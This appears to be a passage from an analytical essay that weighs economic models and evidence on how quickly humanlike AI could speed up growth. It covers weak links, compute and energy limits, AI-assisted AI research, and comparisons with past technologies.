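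The 19% estimate assumes that nothing else changes, so the office workers whom AI replaces produce nothing afterwards. If all of them moved into the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the same model would give a gain of about 48%. Retraining lawyers as electricians or nurses would take years, so 19% may be closer to the truth at first.

If AI could never do some tasks, growth would eventually stop almost completely. If AI did 95% of tasks without limit and people always had to do the other 5%, output would rise about 3.6-fold, assuming an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3. After that, it could grow only as fast as people got better at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year.

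They also simulate the future, with AI gradually taking over more tasks in both production and research. On the slow path, machines improve at the rate they have averaged across American business since 1950. In the March 2026 draft, income per person in 2060 is then only 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. On the fast path, all machines improve as quickly as computers have. Growth reached nearly 10% by 2040 in that draft, and 13% in the version Jones presented in May. Income then becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. (No economy can have infinite income, so the model must leave out a limit that would matter by then.)

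On the slow path, growth looks the same for about 75 years whether AI eventually does every task or leaves 3% to people. No one can therefore tell from today's growth figures whether a permanent weak link exists.

The past rate of automation is the least certain input. To measure it, Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far machines had taken over each one in various years, a measurement they call "heroic". Based on these estimates, machines across American business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT estimated, that minimum falls to 0.1 percentage points.

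In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) argues that weak links explain most of the gap between economists and AI optimists. One optimist reply, Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), accepts the weak-links model but expects robots to match people at general physical work by about 2030. Growth would then be limited by things like energy rather than by slow-improving human labor. The paper predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040.

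This is a reasonable objection to the slow path, whose data end between 2017 and 2023, before AI agents were very useful. But the 30% depends on the robots, and the argument for them is largely that AI's rapid improvement on computer tasks will carry over to physical ones. Driverless cars, which only have to steer, accelerate and brake, took about 15 years to go from finishing a desert course to carrying the public.

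### Advantages that earlier technologies lacked

A company that has trained an AI system can copy it to every data center it rents within hours, whereas Boeing had to build each 747 and Waymo has to buy each car. Every copy is as skilled as the first, while each new human doctor needs a decade of training. If one copy of an AI system learns to audit a shipping company, its developer can give that skill to all of them in the next update.

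AI could also help build its own complements. Unlike electric motors, which couldn't redesign the factories around them, a humanlike AI could do much of the equivalent work itself. It could write tests that make its own code easy to check, put a firm's scattered records into a usable form, train the staff, and help design robots to remove the physical bottleneck. Weak links earn high profits because they are scarce, so companies would have a strong reason to use AI on them first.

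Running costs may keep falling too, although Toby Ord has argued that the newest abilities cost more each year. If running costs do keep falling, even a system that at first costs several times a salary would become cheap within a few years. None of the physical technologies had all of these advantages. Solar panels got cheaper very quickly, but people still had to make and install more than a billion of them a year.

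### Restrepo's model

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Yale economist Pascual Restrepo works out what happens in the long run if AI can eventually do all work. He assumes that AI can do any kind of work with a finite amount of computing, though some kinds may require an enormous amount, and that the world's computing keeps growing without limit.

He then divides work into two types. The economy can't keep growing without more bottleneck work, such as producing energy, growing food or doing science. It can keep growing with a fixed amount of supplementary work, such as theater or hospitality.

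Suppose that people maintain the power lines while computers do everything else. The supply of computing grows every year and the number of people doesn't, so power-line maintenance becomes scarcer compared with everything else and its price rises. Eventually the price exceeds the cost of doing it with computers, however high that is, and computers start doing it too. The same thing happens to every other bottleneck. From then on,

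output = A × (computing + human work, measured in the computing it would take to replace it) + supplementary work left to people

where A is a constant. Human work is limited and computing isn't, so output ends up growing at the same rate as computing. If computers also do scientific research, growth is faster than that, but it doesn't explode as long as computing grows at a steady rate.

Under the formula, computing could add little to output for years before its effect becomes large. Suppose it takes 10^16 operations per second to replace one worker, the low end of the range Restrepo gives for the human brain. Replacing the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers would then take about 3,500 times Bara's figure for all AI computing in 2025. If computing doubled every year from that 2025 level, it would raise output by 0.03% in the first year and by about 50% in the thirteenth. Even this timeline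 is too fast, because the formula applies only after computers have automated every bottleneck.

In this world a worker earns no more than the value of the computing needed to replace them. Labor's share of income shrinks toward zero, but total wages don't fall below their pre-AI level, because people could always form a separate economy without AI and earn what they used to. Restrepo notes that this argument fails if both economies need the same scarce land or energy.

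The growth result has the same weakness, because output stops keeping pace with computing if computers also need copper, land or electricity whose supply can't grow fast enough. The model gives no dates, and it takes the growth of computing as given, although chip factories are part of the economy. It could therefore underestimate growth if AI speeds up chip production, or overestimate it if AI runs short of power.

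Restrepo distinguishes two kinds of transition. If the methods exist but computing is scarce, AI takes over tasks gradually as it becomes cheap enough to run. If computing is plentiful but methods are scarce, each breakthrough displaces workers suddenly. An early humanlike AI that was very expensive to run would belong to the first kind.

Several people in this debate have ties to AI companies. Restrepo sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, and Jones took leave from Stanford in June 2026 to work at Anthropic, after finishing the journal article that sets out his view. Neither forecast is the most appealing one for an AI company's investors.

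### How many AI workers could the world's chips run?

If output is going to follow computing, it matters how many workers the present supply could replace. A rough estimate needs only a few assumptions:

- The world had 10^22 operations per second of AI computing in 2025, which is Bara's figure. That is about 10 million chips like Nvidia's H100, at 10^15 each.
- Chips do useful work at 30% of their maximum speed.
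- An AI works 168 hours a week and a person works 40, so each AI does the hours of 4.2 people.
- A chip rents for $2 an hour, so renting all of them would cost about $175 billion a year.

| Computing per AI worker, operations per second | Basis | Full-time workers it could replace | Computing cost per worker per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | A model with 500 billion active parameters that writes 100 tokens a second | 126 million | $1,400 |
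| 10^16 | Low estimate for the human brain | 1.3 million | $140,000 |
| 10^18 | High estimate for the human brain | 13,000 | $14 million |

The Bun rewrite helps to narrow this enormous range. At list prices, the AI cost about $55,000 for each year of engineering work it replaced. At that rate, $175 billion of computing would replace about 3 million engineers, or about 6 million if computing made up only half of the list price. One project is weak evidence, and Bun was unusually easy to check, so ordinary work might take more computing. But it suggests that the true figure is well below the top row for now.

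Six million extra engineers would greatly help the software industry, but if each added $250,000 of output a year, the total would be $1.5 trillion, only a little over 1% of world output. These calculations also assume that the chips are used for nothing else, when they are already in heavy use for other work.

Scarce chips could also make AI labor expensive if most companies used it heavily, even if it looks cheap while few do. An AI engineer that costs $55,000, against $250,000 for a human, has a cost ratio of 0.22. Many more than 6 million employers might want an engineer at that price, and they would bid against each other for chips until most of them dropped out. Chip rents could rise more than fourfold before an AI engineer cost as much as a person. Chip owners would then collect most of the benefit, and the number of chips would still limit output.

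High rents would encourage companies to make more chips, but new factories take years to build and the chips need electricity. In its latest World Energy Outlook, the International Energy Agency projects that data centers will use 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from about 485 in 2025. AI facilities account for about three-quarters of the increase. The constraints the agency lists include delays in grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment.

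An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, so the extra electricity for AI would run about 31 million more H100s. If newer chips did three times as much work with the same electricity, the world would have about ten times as much AI computing in 2030 as in 2025. That would be enough for around 60 million AI engineers at Bun's rate, compared with 3.5 billion human workers.

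Better software could matter more than all of this. If the computing needed for a given task fell by two-thirds each year from 2026 to 2030, each chip would do 81 times as much work by the end, and chips that could run 60 million AI workers could run nearly 5 billion. The cost of solving ARC puzzles has fallen much faster, though puzzles may overstate the broader trend. Chips and power would therefore probably limit the effects of early humanlike AI for a few years rather than decades, unless efficiency gains slowed sharply.

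### Is AI speeding up its own development?

AI might help AI researchers improve efficiency faster. If each generation of models helps to build the next, progress could speed up until only the other bottlenecks limit it. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a single number represents the strength of this kind of feedback across the economy. Growth settles at a steady rate if the number is below 1 and keeps accelerating if it is above 1. The number is about 0.95 on their slow path and 2.06 on the fast one. Even at 0.95, growth would eventually settle at 19% a year, but only after a very long time.

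The evidence from the companies is mixed. In November 2026 METR published an independent assessment based on Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

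Google DeepMind had reported the month before that it saw no significant speed-up, even though AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, the company's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed one new model's unusually high score to more computing and organizational investment. But in an interview published by The News International on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google DeepMind executive, said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

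METR's finding deserves the most weight because an outside group examined the data. Kavukcuoglu gave no figures in his interview and may have meant something looser than a measurable acceleration. Anthropic may also be using its models more heavily in research than the other company. In addition, a measure of well-specified tasks could rise quickly while a broader index doesn't.

The bottleneck formula would also allow about a doubling if AI had taken over half of the work. By the same formula, a tenfold acceleration would require AI to speed up more than 90% of the work. Training runs and large experiments may be hard to speed up, because they depend on the supply of chips. If they took a third of a project's time and AI made everything else instantaneous, research would go only three times as fast.

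Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, doubts that automating research tasks will speed up research. He points out that AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, but those companies still need software engineers and ship products only moderately faster. He expects people to keep doing the work between the tasks, which is essential but hard to specify. He also worries that researchers who use similar models will have similar ideas. These are good reasons not to measure progress by the share of work AI does, but METR measured how fast the models were improving and found a change.

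### AI as normal technology

Narayanan is also one of the main defenders of the view that AI will spread at an ordinary pace. He and Sayash Kapoor set it out in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. "Normal" is slightly misleading, since they also use it for electricity and the internet. They meant that AI would be a tool that people adopt over decades, not something like a separate species.

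In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organizational change will determine how quickly its effects appear. They criticize both those who expect superintelligence to remove every bottleneck and those who treat existing institutions as fixed and want technology to fit around them. They are interested in which bottlenecks people could safely remove.

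Kapoor and his coauthors use medicine as their main example. AI may well find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials take years. If a drug needed four years of discovery and eight of trials, and AI made discovery ten times faster, the total would fall from 12 years to 8.4. They ask whether regulators could accept more computer-based testing, or whether trials could run more efficiently.

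AI can sometimes make a bottleneck less important without speeding it up, which is one possible reply to the argument that bottlenecks would stall its economic effects. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If AI chose better candidates and three in ten succeeded, the same number of trials would produce three times as many drugs, with no change in the rules.

Kapoor and his coauthors also describe a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their experiments, frontier agents wrote research papers that expert reviewers rejected outright. This fits the evidence from companies, where agents do best on work with thorough tests. But the best agents are improving quickly, and the researchers plan to repeat the experiments with newer ones. A failure in 2026 is weak evidence about an AI that can, by definition, do most of what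 people do at work.

*AI is not normal technology* argues that AI's effects may well arrive gradually at first, but that this doesn't make it the same kind of thing as past technologies. A system that starts out as a slow-spreading tool could later do things that no tool has done. The essay is right that a gradual start is weak evidence that AI will resemble past technologies, because both sides expect one. Even the fast path in Jones and Tonetti's model starts with growth of about 4% a year.

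In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), the philosopher Dan Williams takes a position between the two sides. He separates claims about where AI is heading from claims about how fast and how far it will go. Someone can accept that AI will automate much of its own development and still doubt that it will compress a century of progress into a decade. This distinction is useful for early humanlike AI because the case for eventual transformation is much stronger than the case for any particular date.

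Competition may be the best argument against a very slow transition. Established firms can take decades to reorganize, as factory owners did, but a new firm can build itself around AI from the start. If its costs are much lower, its rivals have to adapt or close. New firms would move slowest in health care, law and education, where licenses and rules keep them out.

### How far history can guide the forecast

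Skeptics point to the slow spread of electricity, while optimists point to exponential trends in computing. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that disagreements about AI's future are largely disagreements about how to read the history of technology, and that technical experts are no better placed than anyone else to settle them. It cites the historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the growth of coal extraction. By 1909 he was predicting that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

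Case studies can show how a technology fails but not how often, because famous cases are a biased sample. Suppose 100 technologies work in the laboratory and ten of them transform the economy. If historians write about those ten and the ten most spectacular failures, their readers will think that half of such technologies succeed, when only a tenth do. Concorde and Iridium are famous partly because they lost so much money. People rarely write books about technologies that failed cheaply or did moderately well in one industry.

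The steady growth of 2% a year may be a better guide, because nobody chose it for being dramatic. But it covers only one country over 150 years, and perhaps half a dozen general-purpose technologies. A longer record includes at least one great acceleration, since income per person hardly grew anywhere before about 1800.

Jones also offers two explanations for the 2% growth rate. Perhaps great inventions don't speed up growth, or perhaps growth would have slowed without them. If the second is right, AI might only keep growth at 2% for a few more decades. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) adds that the most valuable result might be longer and healthier lives, which growth figures would mostly not measure.

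The history of how earlier technologies were adopted would be least useful as a guide if AI could do most of the work of adapting businesses to use it. People had to work out how to use every earlier general-purpose technology, which took time because engineers were scarce and learned by trial and error. A humanlike AI could study the records of a thousand factories, propose a new layout for each one and test it in simulation within a day. But somebody would still have to pour the concrete and move the machines, and the owner would have to agree to close the plant for a few weeks. An owner whose old factory made a product for $80 would also have no reason to build a new one that made it for $85.
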